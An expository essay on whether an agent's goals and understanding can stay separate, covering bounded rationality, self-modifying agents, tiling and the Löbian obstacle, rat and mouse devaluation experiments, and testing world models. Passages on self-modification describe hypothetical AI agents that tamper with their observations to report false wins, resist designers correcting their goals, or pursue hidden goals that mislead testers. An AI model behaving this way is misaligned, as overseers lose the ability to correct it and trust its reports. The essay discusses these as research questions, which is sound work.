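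This reply is convincing for sums, but less so for shortcuts. Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) describes a traveller who takes the first hotel room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She turns down an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and later books a barely adequate one for almost $150. She would probably reverse this choice if she thought about it. Her four thresholds are part of how she searches, but they are also a rough copy of what she wants. If an engineer changed her utilities so that she no longer cared about breakfast, she would keep rejecting rooms without it until someone changed the thresholds too.

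### Deciding how long to decide

Working out whether a computation is worth doing also takes effort. If Clara used 0.6 units of effort to decide whether to do the sum, and then did it, she would expect 11 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 9.9, which is less than she would get by choosing A immediately. Considering first whether that decision was worth making would take effort too.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) sets out the regress in symbols. A perfectly rational agent chooses the policy π with the highest utility, U(π). An agent that allows for the cost C(π) of evaluating each policy instead looks for the highest value of

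U(π) − C(π)

But finding this also takes effort, and allowing for that effort creates a third problem, and so on. In Thorstad's example, someone deciding how much to save for retirement can first choose how to think about her savings, and before that, how to choose between ways of thinking. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) uses the name "Hamlet's problem" for the difficulty of knowing when one has thought enough.

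Some theorists define a limit to the series of problems and look for the best option there. Thorstad objects that each level takes much more effort to solve than the last and that higher levels soon add very little, so the limit hardly resembles a problem that any real agent faces. He also cites Mongin's result that a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the state of the world.

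A more practical response is to stop looking for the best way to think. *Defeasible Decisions* accepts a method that isn't the best at a given moment, since the agent will soon revise it. Hay and colleagues study a short-sighted rule that treats each computation as the last. An agent that follows this rule never thinks when the best policy would be to stop, but it often stops too early, because changing a decision may take several computations. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that, with a good reasoner, choosing computations perfectly may be worse than not choosing them at all, since it can lead to the same answer with more computation. Spending a moderate amount of computation on the choice can do better than either. Designers can also work out in advance which program will perform best on a given machine, which *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* calls *bounded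 optimality*.

An agent that chose its computations perfectly would eventually stop. Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations it performs is at most the expected gain from knowing everything divided by the cost of each computation. In the savings example, this limit is 1/0.5 = 2 for Clara and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for Dan. But on a particular occasion the agent may spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose it is comparing an option that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and it can simulate trials of the second. If successes and failures balance, its beliefs are back where they started. It can't recover the effort it has spent, so if a trial was worthwhile at the start, another is worthwhile now, and this can happen any number of times.

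All these practical solutions rely on a rule that the agent follows without working out whether it is the best one. The rule balances accuracy against effort, and that balance depends on how much mistakes matter. In a puzzle that Thorstad discusses, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad argues that people who reason sensibly will accept some wrong answers like this, because checking every quick answer would take too much effort.

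Suppose a woman who does puzzles for fun starts work in a pharmacy. Her habit of trusting quick answers suited puzzles, but she will make dangerous mistakes until she changes it. The habit needn't be one of her values, but it was adjusted to them, so a person who gains a new goal may also need to learn to think differently.

### Rewriting one's own goals

Some agents might be able to change their goals as well as how they think. In 2008, Omohundro argued that an intelligent agent would try to keep its goals, because its future self is more likely to achieve a goal if it still wants to. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give this argument a mathematical form and show where it fails. In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent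 will use next. They compare three agents:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its own actions as if it couldn't change itself.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts how its changed self would act.

In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves, and its utility is 1 if it wins. It finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it wins 60% of its games now and would win 10% if it no longer cared about winning. Suppose also that it gives each future game 0.9 times as much weight as the one before. A 60% win rate over all future games is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

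| Agent | Keeps its goal | Types the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent to typing it, so it might change itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone because it predicts that changing it would lose more games. All three may know the same amount about chess and start with the same utility function. Whether the goal lasts depends on how the agent combines its utility function with its predictions.

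Hibbard had shown that an agent won't modify its utility function if it changes itself only when doing so would strictly increase its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition. They prove that even if a realistic agent breaks ties arbitrarily, every version of itself that it adopts will act as well as possible by the original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

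The proof assumes that the agent starts with the best possible policy, that it knows what every change to itself would do, and that changing itself doesn't affect its beliefs about the world. The result holds only for situations that the agent's own choices lead to, and it doesn't rule out the agent tampering with what it observes. For example, a realistic chess player wouldn't rewrite its goal, but it might rewrite the chess program to report that it had won.

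The theorem therefore gives limited support to the view that goals and understanding can stay separate over time. It covers an agent whose utility function scores histories of actions and observations, and new concepts don't change what those histories are. It doesn't cover the agent that wanted diamonds, which could have been determined to keep its goal and still not have known whether carbon-14 counted.

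A realistic agent may even protect its goal in ways that limit its understanding. The agent often estimates that exploring will lower its expected utility, so it may rewrite itself to stop exploring and then never discover that its world model is wrong. If its designers intended its utility function to improve as it learned, it may stop learning in order to keep the function it has. It will also resist their attempts to correct a mistake in its goal.

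### Trusting a successor

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent knows how each new version of itself would behave. An agent without this knowledge needs another reason to trust a new version, which is difficult to find if the new version is cleverer. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper, which *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced. They called an agent *tiling* if it would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, since this produces a repeating pattern. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, if the agents reason by logic alone, one can trust another by proving that whatever the other concludes will be true.

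Imagine a program that controls the gates of a dam. It opens a gate only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that opening it is safe. It is considering handing over to a faster program that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It can't check every decision in advance, or it would gain nothing by handing over. Instead it tries a general argument:

1. The new program will open a gate only if it has proved that opening it is safe.
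2. If the axioms prove that opening a gate is safe, then opening it is safe.
3. So any gate that the new program opens will be safe to open.

The argument looks sound, but the program can't prove the second step. By Löb's theorem, which also explains the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem, if the program could prove the second step for every gate, it could also prove that every gate was safe to open, including one that would flood the town. So as long as its axioms don't prove anything false, it can't prove the second step in general. This limit, called the *Löbian obstacle*, also prevents the program from proving that it can trust itself tomorrow.

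The program could trust a successor with weaker axioms, because a strong set of axioms can sometimes prove that a weaker set is reliable. But that successor could trust only a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last.

Agents that settle for high probability may avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though he didn't show that such agents would keep their properties. They sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility. An agent that relies on probability still has to be very careful if it revises itself often. If each revision independently has a 0.999 chance of preserving its goal, the goal has about a 0.37 chance of surviving 1,000 revisions.

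None of this makes the program's goal part of its understanding. The program could store "keep the town dry" in a separate file and copy it perfectly into the new program. But a copied goal is useful only if the new program reasons well, so the old program can't establish that it has passed on its goal successfully without some grounds for trusting the new program's reasoning.

### Goals about one's own thinking

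Some goals are connected to understanding because they are about the agent's own beliefs. Suppose a mother wants to keep believing that her son is honest, whether or not he is. She then finds letters that might show he has been lying.

For agents with ordinary goals, Tuisov proves that the result of one more computation never has negative value, because the agent can ignore it. Thinking can harm such an agent only by using up time or other resources. But once the mother has read the letters, she can't choose not to be convinced by them. If reading them would help her decide whether to lend him money, a benefit worth 1, but has a 0.4 chance of destroying a belief that she values at 5, then reading them is worth 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1, so she leaves them unread. Tuisov's theory excludes cases like hers because it requires thinking to matter only through the resources it uses and the decision it leads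 to.

The mother's wish to believe in her son and her belief in him are still different states. If she stopped caring whether she believed in him, she might go on believing until she read the letters, and the letters would contain the same evidence whatever she wanted. But changing her belief would also affect whether she has what she wants, and her wish gives her a reason to avoid evidence.

Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis makes an exception for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, a partly playful essay, argues that this exception covers every powerful agent with a goal about the physical world, because such an agent has to include itself in its world model.

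The essay describes an agent with a world model, a value function and a search for the best action. The agent updates its model to match the world, and searches for actions that would make the world match its values. The essay argues that if the model were much more capable than the search, it might supply false predictions that led the search to change the world until the model's errors disappeared. If the search were more capable, it might tamper with the model instead of improving the world. Preventing this would require the agent's values to include "don't break the world model", so a powerful agent couldn't have just any values.

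Readers replied that the thesis claims only that goals and intelligence can vary independently in principle. One of them added that the essay treats the model and the values as two small agents in conflict. Another argued that, in such a conflict, the model might have to invent a horde of zombies on the left to make the search turn right, while keeping track of the fact that there weren't any. On this reader's account, the model would be a complete agent itself, because it would need a second, accurate model and a way to choose between deceptions.

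The essay's author answered that the argument didn't need two small agents. An agent inside the world has to aim at both an accurate model and a better world, and its model is part of that world. A reader replied that accuracy needn't be a separate goal, because anyone who wants to do something difficult has a reason to understand it. An accurate model is therefore a means to nearly every end. The reader admitted that an agent must already have some model to see this.

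Another reader suggested that the agent could build a separate optimiser whose goal referred to the original agent, not to the optimiser. The author replied that the two would still refer to each other, and that the argument depended on circular reference in general.

The readers' argument is stronger. A woman who wants bread has a world model that includes herself walking to the bakery, but her goal is still bread. The essay is right that an agent can't pursue most goals for long with a broken model, but this usually gives the agent a reason to maintain its model. A realistic agent would foresee that a broken model would leave it with less of what it wants now. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover changes to beliefs, but the same reasoning applies to them.

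That reasoning fails when an agent's goal is about its own model of the world. An agent that wanted the world to be full of diamonds would need accurate beliefs about carbon, but one that wanted only to *believe* this would have a reason to corrupt its model.

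## What animals and trained networks show

A designer could change AIXI's goal by giving it another utility function. Nobody can do that to a rat, but an experimenter can make a rat dislike a food it used to like, or give it an appetite it has never had, and then test whether it uses its old knowledge in a new way. If it does, that knowledge didn't depend on what the rat wanted while learning.

### A food that makes rats ill

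Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whatever they did. They then taught one group to dislike the food it had worked for and another group to dislike the free food. Experimenters usually do this by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. The rats could then press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything. Those that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than those that disliked the free food.

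No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't learn by eating it that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was bad. The control group shows that illness hadn't simply put the rats off all food, and a later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

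The rats are like the person who goes off blueberries after food poisoning but still knows where to find them. Their knowledge of the lever stayed the same, but it led them to act differently because their values had changed.

Later experiments complicated this picture. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes studies in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and then fell ill once. These rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. The illness seems to have changed how the sugar would taste to them, but they kept working for it until they tasted it and found out. The psychologist Robert Rescorla got a different result with rats that could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another. After a single bout of illness followed one of the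 foods, the rats did less of the action that had produced that food, even though they hadn't tasted it again.

Balleine and colleagues suspected that the answer depended on how close an action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to get sugar by performing two actions in sequence. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half had to do the reverse. Eight rats were injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill, straight after tasting the sugar. The other eight were injected six hours later, too late to put them off it. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected straight away did less of the second action than the others but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, all the rats were injected straight away, and some then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it again made them do less of the first action but had no effect on the second.

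So a rat seems to track the value of sugar in at least two ways. One value changes as soon as the rat has been ill and guides what it does when the sugar is close. The other depends on how good the sugar was when the rat last tasted it, and guides the earlier steps toward the sugar.

This second record is hard to classify. It helps determine what the rat works for, so it is part of valuing. But it is also a memory of the rat's own likes, and it can be out of date. A man might book a table at a restaurant whose food he no longer enjoys, because he remembers enjoying it. Hume said that a passion can't be mistaken, and perhaps the man's reaction to the food can't be. But his plans rely on an estimate of that reaction, which can be wrong like any other belief. The experiments therefore support separating what a rat knows about levers from how it reacts to sugar, but the rat's planning uses a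 state with features of both.

### A lever that means salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether an animal could come to want something it had only ever hated. They squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the mouths of 12 rats. Just before each squirt, a metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

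After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its squirt, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the signals of a severe lack of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats went up to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

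Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, use this result against the theory that an animal reacts to a cue only according to its *cached value*, a running estimate of how good things have been after that cue. The salt lever's cached value would have been strongly negative, and only new experience could have raised it. The rats also had no pleasant memories of salt. They must have remembered that the lever meant *salt*, not just something bad. Their need for salt then made this memory attractive.

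Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. If we leave out a term for events further in the future, a cue's attraction is roughly

r + log κ

where r is the value the rat has learned for the cue and κ depends on the present state of its brain. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the attraction is just r. With invented numbers, if r is −3 for the salt lever and a lack of salt raises log κ to 5, the lever's attraction becomes 2. But the same increase would give the third lever, whose learned value is about 0, an attraction of 5, and the rats went on ignoring it. So κ must depend on what each lever predicts, and the rat must remember this separately from how good or bad it was.

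Overnight, the injections changed what the rats steered towards, and the rats used their old knowledge of the lever to pursue it. This main finding holds even if the injections didn't change the rats' values. One could reasonably say that a rat always wants salt when it is short of it, just as the woman who goes to the bakery wants bread only when she is hungry. A single utility function could then describe the rat before and after the injections, as long as the state of its body counted as part of each outcome.

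There are better reasons for caution. The rats' approach to the lever was a reaction to a cue, not a plan to get salt, since pressing the lever had never produced any. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier experiments, rats newly short of salt did not repeat the actions that had once produced it until they had tasted salt again, while in others they immediately pressed more on a lever that had been paired with it. Wild animals often run short of salt, so natural selection may have prepared rats for this change. A wholly artificial desire might not connect so easily with a rat's knowledge.

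### Habits

With enough practice, an animal may stop responding to changes in what it wants. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, a press earned a drink only after a delay that varied around 30 seconds. Some mice spent two days on this stage and others seven.

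The experimenters then let each mouse drink as much as it liked for 45 minutes before a ten-minute test in which pressing produced nothing. On one day the mouse drank the flavour it had worked for, and on another day the other flavour. Mice with two days' practice pressed much less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had worked for. Mice with seven days' practice pressed about the same amount on both days.

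In another test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which restarted the wait. The mice with more practice pressed more and so got fewer drinks. They had therefore become less sensitive to what pressing caused, as well as to how much they wanted the drink.

Cached values offer one explanation for why a mouse keeps pressing a lever for a drink after it is full. Suppose each press has a 0.5 chance of producing a drink, and a drink is worth 4 to the mouse. A press is then worth 2. If the mouse stores only the 2, drinking its fill can't lower that number, because the number contains no information about drinks. A 0.25 chance of something worth 8 would have produced the same number. The mouse's belief about the lever and its liking for the drink are combined in the number and can't change independently, so this kind of habit is not separable in mechanism. One could still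 describe the mouse as wanting the drink and believing that the lever produces it, but that description would wrongly predict that the mouse would slow down once it was full.

Dayan and Berridge point out that an animal with a world model can learn from little experience, but has to search through a growing number of possible futures to make a decision. They also note that cached values take much longer to learn, but are available immediately. Beren described the same trade-off between flexibility and efficiency for artificial systems.

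An animal acting from habit may also still have knowledge and preferences that the habit doesn't reflect. Manusky and colleagues used a genetic method to inhibit the dorsolateral striatum in the mice's brains. Mice with seven days' practice then became sensitive again to whether they had drunk their fill and to a reversal of what pressing the lever did. This suggests that they could still use what they knew about the lever and the drink, but that something else normally controlled their pressing. If so, the same brain contains one system in which beliefs and values can change separately and another in which they can't.

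It isn't clear how often practice produces habits. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, gave rats extended training on schedules that rewarded a certain number of presses rather than a press after a delay. The rats' pressing stayed goal-directed and seemed to become more so with training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had just drunk some, though individual rats varied.

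Habits have been even harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three further experiments, in which people practised pressing a key for a reward over three days. When pressing began to make the reward less likely, they slowed down as much as people who had practised less.

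Poor tests may also explain some apparent habits. An animal that still somewhat likes a food has good reason to keep working for it, and Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that experimenters can mistake this for a habit. Manusky and colleagues checked that eight other mice could tell the two flavours apart and drank less of the one they had just had. Those mice had 90 minutes to drink their fill, while the mice in the main experiment had 45. But 45 minutes was enough to change the behaviour of the mice with less practice, so a weak test is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

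### A learning part and a steering part

One theory of the brain, written with future AI in mind, is meant to explain where these different kinds of value come from. It divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part builds a world model, produces thoughts (including plans), and estimates how good each thought is. The steering part, which includes the brainstem, contains reactions that genes largely fix. It usually uses the learning part's estimate but sometimes overrides it, as when a person stubs a toe.

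Suppose a tired man thinks of getting up to eat candy. His brain adds up scores for the parts of this thought, say 5 for eating the candy and −3 for standing up. The total is 2, so he gets up. If the candy is in a locked cupboard and he thinks he has a 0.4 chance of opening it, the idea of eating it is fainter and adds only 2. The total is now −1, so he stays where he is. His world model estimates how likely the plan is to work, and his learned values determine how good the result would be. This is close to the expected utility formula, although the theory doesn't claim that the brain calculates it exactly.

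The theory could also explain the rats' behavior. The lever makes a rat expect a salty taste. Because the rat's steering part detects the lack of salt, it responds to this expectation with approval instead of disgust, and neither part has to learn anything new.

Learned values are less independent of understanding. According to the theory, a person can like football only if he has a concept of football, because his brain attaches values to concepts in his world model. When something good happens, the brain gives credit to whatever he is thinking about. A man who wins a prize may come to value hard work or the underwear he was wearing, depending on which he was thinking about. This matches Benson-Tilsen's view that what a person values depends on how he understands the world. The theory's clearest division is between the steering part and everything else, which includes both learned values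 and the world model.

The theory also holds that the brain doesn't distinguish deeply between goals and the means to them. The brain gives a score to being on platform four and to being at a sister's wedding, and uses both scores in the same way. If this is right, a person may have no separate list of the goals from which her planning starts. One reader suggested that the brain might treat final goals differently if there were far fewer of them, but nobody in the discussion had evidence that it does.

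Another reader thought that the theory would break down for thoughtful people. Their learned scores are crude, so they often do better when they stop to ask what they are trying to achieve. Their brains would learn to give asking this question a high score, and then to rely on the answer. Eventually they might pursue whatever their world model represented as their goals, and the scores would just reflect that model.

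The theory's author replied that a thought about one's own goals gets its score in the same way as any other thought. "This will fail", for example, becomes unpleasant to think because past failures were unpleasant. This explains why such thoughts can move people to act, but it answers only part of the objection. If a man's brain approves of whatever seems to fit his idea of himself, a change in that idea will change what he does. The idea is part of his world model, so his understanding would determine much of what he values, even though another part of his brain still produced the scores.

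Having separate parts might not make an agent's goals easy to change, either. The author suggested that engineers might change the desires of an AI built like a brain by altering its steering part. A reader objected that such an AI would try to stop them, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would, and the author agreed.

The theory relies partly on introspection, and its author says nobody knows all the details. The animal experiments fit it, but they would also fit other theories that combine a memory of what a cue predicts with a reaction to the body's current state.

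### Recovering a world model from behaviour

A tester can give an artificial agent thousands of goals, whereas an experimenter can change only a few of a rat's desires, and each change takes days. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem published in 2025 by Richens and colleagues about agents that accept goals as instructions. If such an agent does nearly as well as possible on every goal in a large and varied set, including goals with many steps, it must have a world model, and a tester can recover that model from the agent's choices. The theorem covers any system that meets these conditions, including a trained network.

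In Lu and colleagues' version, the tester examines one fact at a time. Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door, and the tester wants to know how likely the robot thinks this is. The robot will press the button nine times. The tester asks it to bring about one of two results, "the door opens exactly three times" or "the door opens exactly four times", and its first move shows which one it has chosen. Four openings are more likely than three if the chance of opening is above 0.4. In general, with n presses and a chance p, r + 1 openings are more likely than r if

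p > (r + 1) / (n + 1)

The tester works through all the pairs, from "none or one" to "eight or nine". If the chance is really 0.64 and the robot always chooses well, it will prefer six openings to either five or seven. These choices fit a chance between 0.6 and 0.7, so the tester estimates it as 0.65.

A robot that chooses less well gives a less precise answer. Lu and colleagues measure this by a failure rate δ. If δ is 0.1, the robot's chance of achieving each goal in the test is at least 0.9 times the best possible chance. They prove that the difference between the tester's estimate and the true chance is at most

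1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ × p(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

as long as δ is below 0.5. For the door, the limits are as follows.

| | 9 presses | 99 presses |
|---|---|---|
| The robot always chooses best (δ = 0) | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| The robot sometimes falls short (δ = 0.1) | 0.091 | 0.035 |

More presses divide the possible chances more finely, but they can't make up for poor choices.

Lu and colleagues test one fact at a time because hardly any agent could meet the requirements of the earlier theorem. They prove that if an agent's choice depends only on its goal and its present situation, and it isn't perfect, then for any allowed failure rate, some sufficiently long goal will make the agent exceed it. For example, if an agent has only 0.9 times the best possible chance of getting past an obstacle, and a goal requires it to do so 50 times, it may have only about 0.005 times the best possible chance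 of achieving the goal.

Real agents' abilities are also uneven. Lu and colleagues mention AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, where success often depends on a single step such as logging in. An agent could have an accurate model of online shops but a wrong model of login pages. It would fail a test of every possible goal, but Lu and colleagues' method can still certify what it knows about shops. They also prove that, beyond the certified facts, any world model a tester builds from the agent's behaviour must differ somewhat from the real world.

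The method assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, that there are finitely many situations and actions, and that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The tester also has to supply the true chance that the door will open, since the certificate shows only whether the agent's choices agree with it. The tester can therefore use the certificate to confirm that an agent is right about something the tester already knows, but not to learn new facts from the agent.

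Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's goals. The test avoids this problem because the tester chooses the goals, but it works only if the agent pursues them. Suppose the robot secretly prefers the door to stay shut. It may choose "six" over "seven" for that reason, and the tester will think the robot's estimate of the chance is lower than it is. If the inferred estimate differs from the true chance, the tester knows that the robot's belief or its goal is wrong, but not which.

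If the robot pursues the goals it is given, the test is good evidence that the robot is separable in description. The tester sees choices made for many different goals, and a single belief about the door explains them all, whereas the woman's neighbour had only one choice about an umbrella to explain. A mouse with a habit would fail a test like this, because it goes on pressing for a drink it no longer wants. Letting a mouse drink its fill of chocolate is a small version of the same test, with only two goals.

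The test provides much less evidence about separability in mechanism, because a lookup table could pass it without any part that represents a belief about the door. To find out whether a network has such a part, an experimenter would have to change something inside the network, as Manusky and colleagues did with their mice, and see whether its choices changed for every goal involving the door and for no others.

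Even that experiment wouldn't change the robot's most basic goal, which is to follow instructions. The robot got that goal from training, and the tester would change only what it is instructed to do with the door. So the experiment wouldn't show whether anyone could remove the goal and leave the robot's knowledge of doors intact.
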